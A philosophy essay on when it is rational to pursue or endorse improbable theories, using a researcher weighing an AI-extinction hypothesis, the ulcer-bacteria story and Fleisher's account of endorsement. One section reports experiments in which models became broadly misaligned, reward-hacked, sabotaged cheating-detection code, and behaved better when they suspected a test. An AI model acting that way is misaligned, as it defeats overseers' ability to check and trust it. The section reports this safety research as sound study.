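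Z can be limited to epistemic goals, such as explanation and understanding, or include practical ones. A theory may be intellectually attractive but too expensive or unethical to investigate. A government may support dull research because it wants the results. Šešelja and colleagues argue that responsible pursuit for practical purposes still requires the research to be epistemically worthwhile. This seems right for Nadia's case. The prospect of extinction makes information about it more valuable, but research that could not produce any information would be useless however much was at stake.

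### Bacteria in the stomach

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. Most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and blamed ulcers on excess acid and stress. Barry Marshall, a young doctor at the same hospital, joined Warren in 1981. They took samples from 100 consecutive endoscopy patients and found the bacteria, now known as *Helicobacter pylori*, in 58 of them, including all 13 who had duodenal ulcers.

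This did not show that the bacteria caused ulcers, since they might have been living in already damaged tissue. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of them and developed gastritis, though not an ulcer. Better evidence came in 1988, when Marshall, Warren and colleagues reported a trial with 100 ulcer patients. Within a year of healing, ulcers came back in 84% of the patients who were still infected and in 21% of those whose infection had cleared. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize.

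Laudan's rule is a poor guide in this case. In 1981 the acid theory had the better record and the better recent progress, because drugs that suppress acid had just transformed the treatment of ulcers. Marshall and Warren couldn't grow the bacteria at first because their laboratory was throwing the plates away after two days. They succeeded only when a plate stayed in the incubator over the Easter weekend of 1982.

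Peirce's standard does much better. The patients were having endoscopies anyway, and a few extra samples cost little. Finding the bacteria just as often in healthy stomachs would have cast serious doubt on the theory within months. The theory could also explain why ulcers healed by acid-suppressing drugs so often returned. A gastroenterologist who gave it a probability of 0.05 should still have wanted someone to investigate it.

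Marshall and Warren's work on ulcers shows that a minority theory can be worth pursuing, but people remember it because they were right. In the 1990s other researchers found a different bacterium, *Chlamydia pneumoniae*, in diseased arteries and suggested that antibiotics might prevent heart attacks. In a trial published in 2005, 4,012 heart patients took an antibiotic or a placebo once a week for a year. Heart-related events occurred in 446 patients in the antibiotic group and 449 in the placebo group. That theory was also well worth testing, but hardly anyone outside medicine has heard of it. To learn how often minority theories turn out to be true, one would need a list that included the failures.

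### Experiments on misaligned models

An AI system is misaligned if it acts on aims that its developers did not intend. Until a few years ago, the case for worrying about misalignment rested mostly on argument. Researchers can now produce misaligned behaviour in the laboratory and study what causes it.

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that recommended that AI enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect almost disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a class on computer security, so the code alone could not have been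 the cause. When *Nature* published the work in January 2026, the researchers reported a rate of about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1. By then a team at OpenAI had traced the effect to patterns of activity inside the model and found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something similar in more realistic training. In work published in November 2025, they gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where they knew cheating would work. Once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved in other ways too. When they asked it to help write code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. If they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour fell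 by 75–90%.

In a third experiment, in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a remedy by training OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the rate at which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model remarked more often that it was probably being tested, and the researchers showed that this suspicion reduced misbehaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model does not suspect a test.

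This research does well by most of the standards above. It does well by Laudan's rule because the field went from a surprising finding to a partial explanation and a partial remedy within months, although a lot of money and talent was going into it and Laudan offers no way to correct for that. It does well by Peirce's because the experiments cost little compared with training a frontier model and were informative whatever the result. If Betley's model had still behaved well on other tasks, researchers would have learned that bad behavior doesn't spread easily from one task to another. Duerr and Fischer mention an argument of this form for the search for the Higgs boson, where physicists expected to learn a great deal whether or not they found the particle.

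The research is also worth pursuing for people with different goals. A company that wants programming assistants that don't cheat has good reason to fund it, even if its managers think extinction is a fantasy. Lichtenstein argues that many scientific disputes seem to be about which theory is better supported but are really about which questions matter and which approach will produce results. People who disagree about M could therefore still agree on a good deal about AI safety research.

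None of this shows that Nadia should join in rather than do something else. That depends on her other options and on what one more software engineer would add.

### Why progress does not make M acceptable

The experiments show that certain kinds of training produce misaligned behaviour in current models. To establish M, one would also have to show that such behaviour will arise in much more capable systems, that developers will fail to notice or correct it, that the result will be extinction rather than a lesser disaster, and that only an enforced halt would prevent it. The experiments bear on the first two of these claims but provide almost no evidence about the others.

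They can still reasonably change Nadia's credence. Suppose she thinks Betley's result was twice as likely if M is true as if it is false, which is generous. Her odds on M double from 15:85 to 30:85, and her credence rises from 0.15 to about 0.26, so she still thinks M is probably false. A second experiment of the same kind would change her credence less, because she would already know much of what it showed.

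Some of the progress counts against M. If a sentence added during training removes most of the misbehaviour, that is some evidence that developers can deal with the problem without a halt. The more problems of this kind safety researchers solve, the more attractive their field becomes on Laudan's rule, and the less likely it is that only a halt can save us. Someone who cites the field's rapid progress as support for M has probably confused finding problems with solving them. (Finding a problem that resists every remedy would be real support.)

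Cabrera finds a similar confusion in the debate over string theory. The theory has had a huge following but no direct experimental support, and both critics and defenders confuse whether physicists should believe it with whether they should work on it, partly because phrases such as "a high degree of trust" can mean either. "Taking AI risk seriously" is ambiguous in the same way. A researcher who says she takes extinction seriously may mean that she expects it or that she thinks somebody should study it. A listener who assumes the first when she meant the second will overestimate how many experts believe M.

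M is also hard to pursue directly. If it is true, the only conclusive test would kill everyone, so nobody could learn the result. If it is false, frontier training might have to continue for decades before everyone agreed that it was. In Nyrup's model, both *a* and *b* are close to zero for M itself. Researchers can instead usefully pursue the claims that M depends on, such as the claim that misaligned aims survive attempts to remove them.

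### Investigating a danger and preventing it

In 1984 it made sense for Marshall to investigate whether bacteria caused ulcers, but health authorities were right to wait for trials before putting every ulcer patient on antibiotics. The investigation exposed a few consenting people to a small risk, and a negative result would still have been useful. Mass treatment would have exposed millions to side effects, with no benefit if the theory was false.

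Research on M differs from an enforced halt in the same way. A researcher who pursues M as a hypothesis wants to know whether it is true, so she succeeds even if she shows that it is false. The purpose of a halt is to prevent extinction, and if M is false, the halt will have caused enormous losses for much less benefit than its advocates expected. The two can also conflict. Betley and MacDiarmid had to create misaligned models to study them, and a halt on frontier training would stop researchers from finding out how more capable models behave.

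The ulcer case differs from M because health authorities could wait for conclusive evidence, although some patients had unnecessary operations in the meantime. If M is true, waiting for conclusive evidence means waiting too long, so it might be right to act on a credence of 0.15. But that argument depends on the size of the danger and the harm from delay, and it would be just as good if M were a hopeless research topic. The fact that M is worth investigating therefore doesn't settle whether Nadia should work for a halt. To decide that, she has to compare the losses a halt would cause with the harm it would be likely to prevent.

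## If probabilities already guide action, what is left for acceptance to do?

To compare the losses from a halt with the harm it would prevent, Nadia needs her credences and some idea of how much each result matters to her. The expected-value rule combines the two, and she never has to use M, or any other uncertain claim, as a premise. Acceptance therefore looks redundant, since accepting a claim would lead her either to the option with the highest expected value, which she could have found without accepting anything, or to a worse one.

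Philosophers who think in terms of probability have pressed this objection for decades. Lance, in *Subjective Probability and Acceptance*, lists Maher, Kaplan and De Sousa among those who deny that acceptance has any role in rational decisions but allow that it matters for assessing knowledge and justifying theories. Richard Jeffrey went further in *Dracula Meets Wolfman* (1970), arguing for partial belief over acceptance. Probabilists like Jeffrey object that acceptance throws away good information. Two people with credences of 0.7 and 0.99 in a claim may both accept it, and from then on they reason as if their evidence were the same.

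### Three projects

Suppose Nadia already works in AI safety and has to choose a project. She has a credence of 0.3 that advanced AI will arrive within three years (a separate claim from M). Project S is a set of emergency measures that will be useful only if it does. Project L trains students, who will be useful only if it arrives later. Project H is a hedge between the two. In invented units of benefit, the choice looks like this:

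| Project | AI within three years (0.3) | AI later (0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| L | 0 | 3 | 2.1 |
| H | 6 | 3 | 3.9 |

S beats L even though Nadia thinks AI probably won't arrive in time for S to be useful, so she can prefer S to L without believing or accepting that it will. If she does accept that AI will arrive within three years, she considers only the first column, where S is worth 10 and H is worth 6, so she picks S and loses 0.9 in expected value.

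Accepting the more likely premise doesn't help much either. If she takes it for granted that AI will arrive later, L and H tie at 3, and she has no basis for choosing between them. But H is much better than L if AI arrives early, so she has no reason to pick L. If *p* is her credence in early arrival, S is worth 10*p* and H is worth 3 + 3*p*, so S is better than H only when *p* is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

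Someone still has to work out the values in the columns. To find that S would be worth 10, Nadia has to imagine that AI is three years away and work out what emergency measures would achieve. AI strategists do something similar when they assume that powerful AI will arrive in a world much like today's, ask what would help, and only then consider how the real future might differ. This is useful, but they only have to suppose the premise for a while, not act on it.

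### Limited time and stable plans

Bratman's defence of acceptance starts from the fact that people have limited time and attention. In real choices, people have to draw up the table themselves, which takes work. If Nadia loses 1.2 units' worth of time drawing up this one, she ends up with 3.9 − 1.2 = 2.7, and would have done better to assume early arrival and start on S at once.

So a shortcut can be worth taking even if it sometimes leads to the wrong option. But Nadia has other shortcuts, such as picking whatever does reasonably well in both cases, which would lead her to H just as quickly. A premise is a good shortcut if the answer hardly changes when the premise is false. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, gives the example of using Newton's laws to calculate where a projectile will land. The laws are strictly false, but over a short distance the error is too small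 to matter. The premise of early arrival is a bad shortcut for Nadia because her choice depends on whether it is true.

People also need plans that they don't reconsider every morning. In work on the stability of intentions, Bratman defends judging people's habits of sticking to their plans by how well those habits serve them, but only within limits. The limits are meant to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", keeping to a rule even when you can see that breaking it would be better.

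Nadia can have a stable plan of this kind without accepting anything about when AI will arrive. H remains the best choice, or ties for best, at any credence up to 0.43, so she can ignore most of the week's AI news and reconsider only if her credence rises above that figure. Meanwhile, she can hire people and sign a lease on the assumption that she will be working on H next month. The need for stability gives her a reason to stick to her decision, but not to treat an unlikely claim as true when making that decision.

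### When a credence is too vague to use

The calculation so far relies on Nadia having a credence of exactly 0.3, but such a precise number may be hard to justify. Lennertz borrows an example from Adam Elga in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems wrong to insist on any one probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and AI forecasting often feels similar.

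Suppose Nadia can say only that her credence is between 0.2 and 0.4. The vagueness doesn't affect her choice, because H is best throughout that range. But if the range is 0.2 to 0.6, the expected-value rule gives no single answer, because H beats S by 3.9 to 3.0 at 0.3, while S beats H by 5.0 to 4.5 at 0.5.

Elga thinks that nobody should have vague credences, because no sensible rule tells people how to act on them. Suppose someone's credence in rain tomorrow is anywhere from 10% to 80%, and she gets two offers in quick succession. Bet A costs her $10 if it rains and pays $15 if it doesn't. Bet B pays $15 if it rains and costs her $10 if it doesn't. If she takes both, she is certain to gain $5. But if she may use any figure in her range, she can turn down A by using 80%, which gives it an expected value of −$5, and then turn down B by using 10%, which gives it −$7.50. She then misses out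 on the certain $5, even though each refusal looked reasonable.

Sarah Moss replies that a person with a vague credence has to "identify" with one precise probability within its range when she acts. She may later change her mind without new evidence, but people can't normally do this from one moment to the next. Moss's example is someone who can't tell whether her elderly mother would be happier living with her or with her sister in another city. One day she leans towards her own home, and refuses to trade five bus tickets for 5,000 air miles because her mother would enjoy the bus. The next day she leans towards her sister's, and refuses to trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets because she will need the miles for visits. Accepting both trades would have left her with one more ticket, but she doesn't seem irrational.

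Moss says little about what identifying with a figure is, and Lennertz argues that it is acceptance. To identify with a credence of 0.3 in early arrival is to accept that early arrival has a probability of 0.3. Identifying has the features that distinguish acceptance from belief in Bratman's account. Lennertz adds that context matters here, rather than the passage of time. A student can use Newton's physics in a mechanics class at noon and Einstein's in a cosmology class at one, every day, without being fickle. The person who turns down both bets is fickle because she switches figures between two decisions of the same kind.

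I find no way for the expected-value rule to do this job by itself, since it needs a number before it can recommend anything.

 

However, Nadia accepts a probability in this way. If she settles on 0.5, she still allows an even chance that AI will arrive later, and H's usefulness in that case still counts in its favour. Lennertz thinks it is usually irrational to accept a figure outside one's range, and certainty is well outside hers. The same goes for M. If her credence in M were anywhere from 0.05 to 0.3, she could reasonably plan on 0.3, but she would not be justified in planning as if M were true.

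Lennertz does allow exceptions. Suppose you think there is a 1–5% chance that your keys are in your office, and your partner won't help you look unless you both work from 25%. If you need the help, it makes sense to agree. In another exception, a football fan knows that her evidence makes it either 99% or 1% likely that her team won last night, but she can't work out which. She will get $100 if she guesses the result correctly, and for $20 she can phone a friend who knows it. At either 99% or 1%, she should save the $20 and guess. But if she accepts a probability of 50%, a guess is worth $50 and the phone call is worth $80, so she should call.

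A researcher who thinks that AI alignment is either nearly solved or nearly hopeless, and can't tell which, might value an informative experiment for the same reason. But she may not need acceptance. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, and that the chance of success is 0.99 in one and 0.01 in the other, her ordinary credence in success is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. Acceptance adds something only if she can't assign probabilities to the two possibilities.

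Vague credences also let people pick a probability that supports what they already want to do. With a range of 0.2 to 0.6, Nadia can justify either S or H by choosing the right figure, and if she already wants to work on S, she will be tempted to choose 0.5. Lennertz's account rules out switching figures within one decision, but not starting with the convenient one.

### Working from a shared premise

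Acceptance has a clearer use when people work together. Suppose Nadia and a colleague are each writing half of a plan, and the halves are useless unless they fit the same scenario. Two halves written for early arrival are worth 10 if AI arrives early, and two written for late arrival are worth 3 if it arrives late. Nadia, whose credence in early arrival is 0.3, prefers that they both write for early arrival (3.0 against 2.1). Her colleague, whose credence is only 0.2, prefers that they both write for late arrival (2.4 against 2.0). But each would rather write for the other's scenario than produce halves that don't fit.

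If Nadia has already finished her half, her colleague should accept early arrival as a premise for the other half, even though he thinks it unlikely and would have chosen differently if working alone. The expected-value rule justifies this, since 2.0 is better than nothing. Acceptance is useful here because he relies on the premise to do the work. As with the inspection rules, he goes back to his own credence when he decides what to work on next.

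A team can also plan on a shared probability instead of a shared scenario. If its members have credences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, they could agree to plan on 0.3, and would then choose H over S if both were available. That gives them a common basis for their work without requiring anyone to ignore half of the table.

### Planning only for the worlds where work matters

Some people in AI safety go further and plan only for the possible futures in which their work could make a difference. One version of this idea is sound. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 20% chance that it is already too late and all three projects are worth nothing, and that the old table describes the other 80%. The expected values fall to 2.4 for S, 1.68 for L and 3.12 for H, but their order stays the same. Because the hopeless case affects every option equally, she can leave it out of her reasoning without pretending it is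 impossible.

People can also sensibly give more weight to futures in which their work would achieve more. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of a scenario from the good that someone could do in it. Fewer people will have worked on the danger if AI arrives soon, so each of them may matter more, but if it arrives later they will have had longer to build up money, staff and understanding. Forethought roughly estimates that a future in which humans keep control would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027. Someone who could cut the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good.

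tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, applies this approach to a two-year master's degree that would make someone 40% more effective afterwards. If she assumes that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033, she can work for seven years without the degree or five years with it, and 5 × 1.4 = 7, so the options tie. tlevin then drops the single date and spreads the important decisions about AI over time, with 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The degree now wins. But if work before 2029 has three times the usual leverage and work after 2036 a third of it, the degree loses badly, because she would be studying when she could do the most good. The leverage figures are guesses, as tlevin admits. Still, anyone who disagrees can change them and see what follows, which is harder to do with a date that everyone has agreed to assume.

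In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord makes a more general case against assuming a date. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates at the time implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Someone who planned on the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord also compares officials who pick whichever credible date suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Ord's argument is compatible with Lennertz's point about vague credences. A mayor who can't decide between 15% and 25% may settle on either figure, because both would lead him to prepare an evacuation plan.

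Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought extinction close to certain, raised a different objection in 2022. When critics tell someone that his clever scheme for saving the world almost certainly won't work, he may reply that everyone will die if it doesn't, so he may as well assume it will. According to Yudkowsky, people who reason this way don't stop at one assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they assume it away for the same reason, and they don't keep count. He thought that if expected value ever justified betting everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it only once.

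The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a project will work only if AI arrives within three years, the leading governments cooperate and a particular safety technique succeeds. If each has a probability of 0.3 and they are independent, the probability of all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. A project worth 10 if all three hold has an expected value of 0.27, and it would have to be worth about 144 to match H. The premises may not be independent, though. The joint probability is higher if the technique is more likely to succeed when governments cooperate, and lower if early arrival leaves governments no time to cooperate.

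Someone who assumes a premise also overlooks the harm a project might do if the premise is false. Suppose that if AI arrives late, S would not only be useless but would also discredit the people who had raised the alarm, giving it a value of −2. Its expected value drops to 3.0 − 1.4 = 1.6, which is below even L's. If Nadia has accepted that AI will arrive early, she leaves this harm out of her calculation.

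Jeffrey Ladish replied to Yudkowsky in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is losing badly should work out which draws could still save her and play as if one of them is coming. Ladish thinks people who expect AI to go badly should look for similar chances, but he agrees with Yudkowsky that they shouldn't bet on "comfortable improbabilities". Instead, they can work on something that must succeed for humanity to survive, even if they doubt the rest of the plan will succeed.

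That distinction is a good one, but it makes acceptance less important. If every route to survival requires a reliable way of detecting deception in AI systems, a researcher can work on detection without assuming that she will succeed, even if she thinks she will probably fail. Commenters on Ladish's essay also pointed out that a card player knows what is in her deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways AI might go well. Someone who stakes everything on the one way she has thought of may ruin others she hasn't noticed. Another commenter worried that a hundred people following the advice separately would often work against each other, so they would also lose the main benefit of a shared premise.

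### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

The expected-value rule has problems of its own. Suppose a stranger tells you that unless you hand over your savings, 10²⁰ people in another galaxy will die. You give this a probability of one in a trillion. The expected loss is still a hundred million lives, so the rule seems to require you to pay, and if you hesitate, the stranger can name a bigger number. Hardly anyone thinks you should pay. Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold, but any threshold looks arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one. Others would limit how much any outcome can count, which implies that beyond some point further deaths hardly matter.

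Most people take it for granted that the stranger is lying. This may be acceptance at its most useful, but they are already almost certain of what they accept, so the example doesn't support someone who wants to accept a claim she thinks is false.

Nadia's credence of 0.15 in M is much too high to raise this problem, but her own chance of changing the outcome may be small enough to do so. If her work has a one in a hundred million chance of preventing the deaths of eight billion people, it saves 80 lives in expectation, which is a great deal for one career. But if the true chance is a thousand times smaller, the figure is 0.08, and she can't reliably tell which is right. Accepting M wouldn't help her, because she needs to know how much difference one more person would make.

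## Why would a field want people committed to views that are probably wrong?

How much difference one more person makes depends largely on how many people are already doing the same work. Suppose ten researchers are trying to solve a problem with two possible approaches. Approach A is right with probability 0.8 and approach B with probability 0.2. Nobody can solve the problem with the wrong approach, and each person using the right one has an even chance of solving it, independently of the others. If *n* people use the right approach, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.5ⁿ.

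If all ten choose A, the approach more likely to be right, the field's chance of success is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or 0.799. The tenth person on A adds less than 0.001 to that figure, but would add 0.1 by moving to B.

| People on A | People on B | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.799 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.898 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.969 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.975 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.969 |

The field does best with four of its ten people on B, even though B is probably wrong. A fifth person on B lowers the total, because she would do more good on A. So a researcher deciding whether to work on B needs to know both its probability, 0.2, and how many people already work on it.

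Philip Kitcher pointed out in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that researchers who each pick the most probable theory will all pick the same one, which is bad for the field. His solution, which Michael Strevens developed in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), relies on researchers' ambition. If everyone on the successful approach shares the credit equally, the tenth person on A can expect 0.08 of the prize, while somebody working alone on B can expect 0.1, so one person moves. A second person would get only 0.075 on B, against 0.089 for staying on A, so nobody follows. Shared credit therefore puts nine people on A and one on B, which is much better than all ten on A but well short of the best split. If the field instead rewards each newcomer for how much she adds to the field's chance of success, people who join one at a time end up with six on A and four on B. Strevens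 argues that the scientific custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first pushes researchers in roughly this direction.

### Ellie and the sunset moth

In *Rational Endorsement*, Will Fleisher objects that nobody should have to want fame to have a good reason to work on B. His example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think its brilliant colours warn predators that it is toxic. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use the colours to signal to each other. Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely, but hardly anyone is working on the signalling theory, so she takes it up. She publishes evidence for it, defends it against objections and sometimes asserts that it is true. Outside work, she admits she doesn't believe it.

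Fleisher calls her attitude endorsement. Someone who endorses a theory in a field of research:

1. is disposed to assert it, or to express commitment to it in some other way;
2. thinks she has an obligation to defend it;
3. uses it as a premise in her further reasoning;
4. plans her research partly around it;
5. stays committed to it in the face of contrary evidence;
6. regards it as a live option, meaning that she doesn't know it to be false;
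7. aims, in endorsing it, to help inquiry succeed.

The first five apply only within the field. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher now describes the seven features as typical of endorsement rather than necessary, and allows that a person can both believe and endorse a theory.

The third feature makes endorsement a kind of acceptance, and more demanding than pursuit. Ellie could test the signalling theory for years without asserting it. The sixth feature excludes an engineer who designs bridges with Newton's mechanics, since she knows that it is strictly false. Because of the seventh, Nadia isn't endorsing M in Fleisher's sense if she works on it only to prevent extinction and wouldn't mind if nobody ever found out whether it was true.

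The arithmetic about the ten researchers shows that somebody should work on B, but not that they should endorse it, since a sceptic who runs good experiments would do. Fleisher gives two further arguments for endorsing a theory rather than just working on it. First, some objections and contrary results turn out to be misleading, so a field will lose good theories if people drop expensive research programmes at the first serious setback. Second, people reason better when somebody argues with them. For example, groups whose members start out disagreeing do better on logic puzzles. When palaeoanthropologists disagreed about whether small skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores belonged to a new human species or to modern humans with a growth disorder, both sides looked for new evidence and re-examined old assumptions.

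The second argument has a weakness, because the palaeoanthropologists presumably believed what they were saying and Ellie doesn't. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that groups produced more original solutions when one member really disagreed with the rest than when a member had been told to play devil's advocate. Ellie is more committed than a devil's advocate, since she hopes the signalling theory is true and has staked years of work on it, but nobody seems to have tested whether people like her stimulate a group as much as a believer would.

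Fleisher also gives a formal rule for choosing what to endorse. A researcher should pick the theory with the highest expected epistemic value, which takes account of truth, informativeness and how much her own work would add. Once she has endorsed a theory, it gets a bonus, which he calls inertia. Suppose theory B is worth 6 to her and theory A is worth 5, and endorsing B earns it a bonus of 3. If a bad result lowers B to 4, the bonus brings it to 7 and she should stay with it. If B falls to 1, its total is only 4 and she should switch to A. The rule can't settle when she should switch until somebody fixes the size of the bonus, and Fleisher says only that it should be large enough to outweigh significant drops in probability. A researcher who sets her own bonus can make it so large that she never has to switch.

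### Reasons that are not evidence

Almost nobody works on the signalling theory, and that is a good reason for Ellie to work on it. If anything, though, it is also evidence that the theory is false, since other entomologists have presumably looked at it and decided against it. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, calls reasons like Ellie's inquisitive reasons and divides them into two groups.

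Promise reasons concern the theory itself. One is that the theory is testable, because a test is informative even if the theory fails it. Another is that the theory offers a useful analogy. Physicists who pictured gas atoms as billiard balls could work out how the atoms should behave, and then check. Even an anomaly, a fact the theory can't explain, can be a promise reason. Astronomers who thought the sun went round the earth had trouble explaining why the planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Their attempts to fix the theory led to fruitful research, and their failure gave everyone else better evidence that it was wrong.

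Social inquisitive reasons concern how working on a theory affects other people in the field. Working on a theory might improve the division of labour, stop the field from agreeing too early, or start a useful argument. Fleisher applies this idea to the bacterial theory of ulcers, and suggests that a rational credence in it around 1980 was about 0.15, the same as Nadia's credence in M, while the share of researchers working on it was about zero.

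Inquisitive reasons can differ between people. A researcher with access to a brain scanner has more reason to take up a theory that scans can test. She may also have more reason to work on a theory she invented, because she will defend it with more energy. Fleisher thinks this is a respectable reason to endorse the theory, even though it would be a bad reason to believe it.

This could let in almost anything, so Fleisher requires an inquisitive reason to help inquiry in a way that counts by the field's standards. Suppose a laboratory that works on one theory is next to a good sandwich shop, and you think better when you've had lunch. Working there would help inquiry a little, but it would be odd to call the sandwiches an epistemic reason to endorse the theory. Fleisher compares this to a chess player who moves a rook because the movement will expose an intimidating tattoo. The move may help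 him win, but not in a way that counts as good chess. Similarly, the fact that most of Nadia's friends are in AI safety doesn't give her an inquisitive reason, even if she would work harder among friends.

### Lowering a credence and carrying on

An objection to conciliationism shows what endorsement can do. Fleisher's *How to Endorse Conciliationism* gives the example of Connie, a philosopher who defends conciliationism and then meets equally competent philosophers who reject it. Her own theory requires her to lower her credence in it, and her credence falls below 0.5. Critics conclude that she has to give up the theory, and so nobody can remain a conciliationist for long among people who aren't.

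Fleisher replies that the critics assume a person must abandon any theory she isn't justified in believing. If Connie endorses conciliationism, she can lower her credence in it when others disagree, as it requires, and go on defending it. Conciliationism may still be what she should work on, because it needs defenders and the debate would be poor if every philosopher in it had given up on one side.

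Nadia can use the same reply. A colleague who tells her that her low credence in M commits her to leaving AI safety research is making the same mistake as Connie's critics. But the reply applies only to research. Fleisher holds that practical decisions and policy advice should not rest on a theory someone merely endorses.

Other philosophers have proposed different attitudes for people in Connie's position:

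- Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief*, recommends inclination, the view a person reaches when she deliberately sets aside the fact that others disagree.
- Sanford Goldberg's attitude is speculation, which a person may combine with publicly championing a view, but only if she thinks it more likely than not.
- Catherine Elgin recommends acceptance, in Cohen's sense.
- Michele Palmira calls the attitude hypothesizing, and means a leaning towards one answer while the question is still open.

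These differences matter when Nadia's credence in M is 0.15. She can't speculate in Goldberg's sense that M is true, because she thinks it's probably false. She can be inclined towards M only if the arguments alone would have persuaded her before she took the experts' views into account. She doesn't seem to have Palmira's leaning either, since she leans towards thinking M is false. She can still accept M in Elgin's sense or endorse it in Fleisher's, but of the two, only Fleisher explains why the needs of the field should count.

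### Is endorsement spineless?

Elizabeth Jackson, in *How Low Can You Go?*, thinks endorsement is too weak to be a real commitment. She believes factory farming is wrong. If someone tells her this belief is irrational because philosophers disagree, it is little comfort to hear that she may still act as if it were true. Endorsement looks even worse to her because it applies only within a particular field. A philosopher could defend a theory in a lecture, disown it outside work, and endorse a contradictory theory in another branch of philosophy.

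Jackson proposes instead that people respond to disagreement by adjusting their credences and leaving their beliefs alone. Credences are fine-grained, so they can reflect every bit of evidence, including how many competent people disagree. Believing something, by contrast, means taking a stand on what the world is like. So a philosopher may believe her favourite theory while her credence in it is middling or even low. This would combine the conciliationist's humility with the firmness of people who keep their views despite disagreement.

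Fleisher concedes that it can be reasonable to keep some controversial beliefs despite disagreement, and that Jackson's belief about factory farming may well be one of them. People can see that the animals suffer, and those who enjoy eating them have an obvious motive for disagreeing. But for an abstract theory about rationality, where neither side has a special excuse for being wrong, he thinks low confidence is the only honest response. Someone who keeps working on such a theory, even when it hurts her career, has plenty of courage. Marshall and Warren kept working on their theory when the evidence was against them. In their position, someone who needed to believe a theory before working on it would have had to give up or deceive herself.

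Jackson's proposal is most plausible when a theory has many rivals. If your favourite has a credence of 0.3 and seven others have 0.1 each, you can naturally say you believe your favourite, although it's probably false. M has only one rival, its own negation, and Nadia gives that 0.85. It would be baffling for her to say "I believe M, but I think it's almost six times as likely to be false." Jackson is also writing about philosophical theories that people identify with, and treating a forecast about extinction the same way would be a stretch. At 0.15, Nadia is better off endorsing M, and if someone asks whether she believes it, she can honestly say no without being cowardly.

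### Does inquiry have norms of its own?

Another objection is that Fleisher's reasons are just ordinary practical reasons. Thorstad (2022), in *There are no epistemic norms of inquiry*, argues that no epistemic "ought" applies to inquiry. Philosophers think belief has its own norms partly because practical benefits are the wrong kind of reason for a belief. But practical benefits can be good reasons to inquire, as when someone checks the weather forecast because they want to have a picnic.

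Ordinary judgements seem to support Thorstad. If you are reading a fascinating philosophy book and notice smoke outside the window, you should go and look, however much you would have learned by reading on. A detective who goes home to her family at night could have gathered more evidence by staying, but nobody thinks she ought to have. Thorstad concludes that what people ought to investigate depends on all their reasons taken together.

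Fleisher's example on the other side is Archer, an archaeologist who cares a great deal about the weather but not about the truth. He can join the many researchers testing whether a style of pottery had a Mayan origin, or work almost alone, in the cold, on the theory that it was Inuit. Fleisher thinks that Archer has an inquisitive reason to work on the Inuit theory, and that other people can fault him as an inquirer if he doesn't, even though he has no desire to help inquiry. Fleisher's later *Epistemic Practices* explains how such criticism can apply to people who don't share the goal. Inquiry, like bowling, is a social practice with internal rules. If you join a bowling league only to please a friend, your throws are still good or bad by its rules.

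Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* opens an exchange about Thorstad's later book, *Inquiry Under Bounds*. In that exchange, Alexandra Peláez similarly argues that investigating a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time but can still be done well or badly, depending on how the investigator treats sources and counterevidence. Thorstad replies that he can agree, because calling an inquiry good of its kind doesn't settle what anyone ought to do. Z Quanbeck suggests that an inquiry could be epistemically rational even when it isn't rational overall. Thorstad answers that he could learn more by copying Derek Parfit, who ate cold meals and read philosophy while brushing his teeth, but would rather have a good dinner and brush his teeth in peace. *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* also treats the norms of inquiry as practical.

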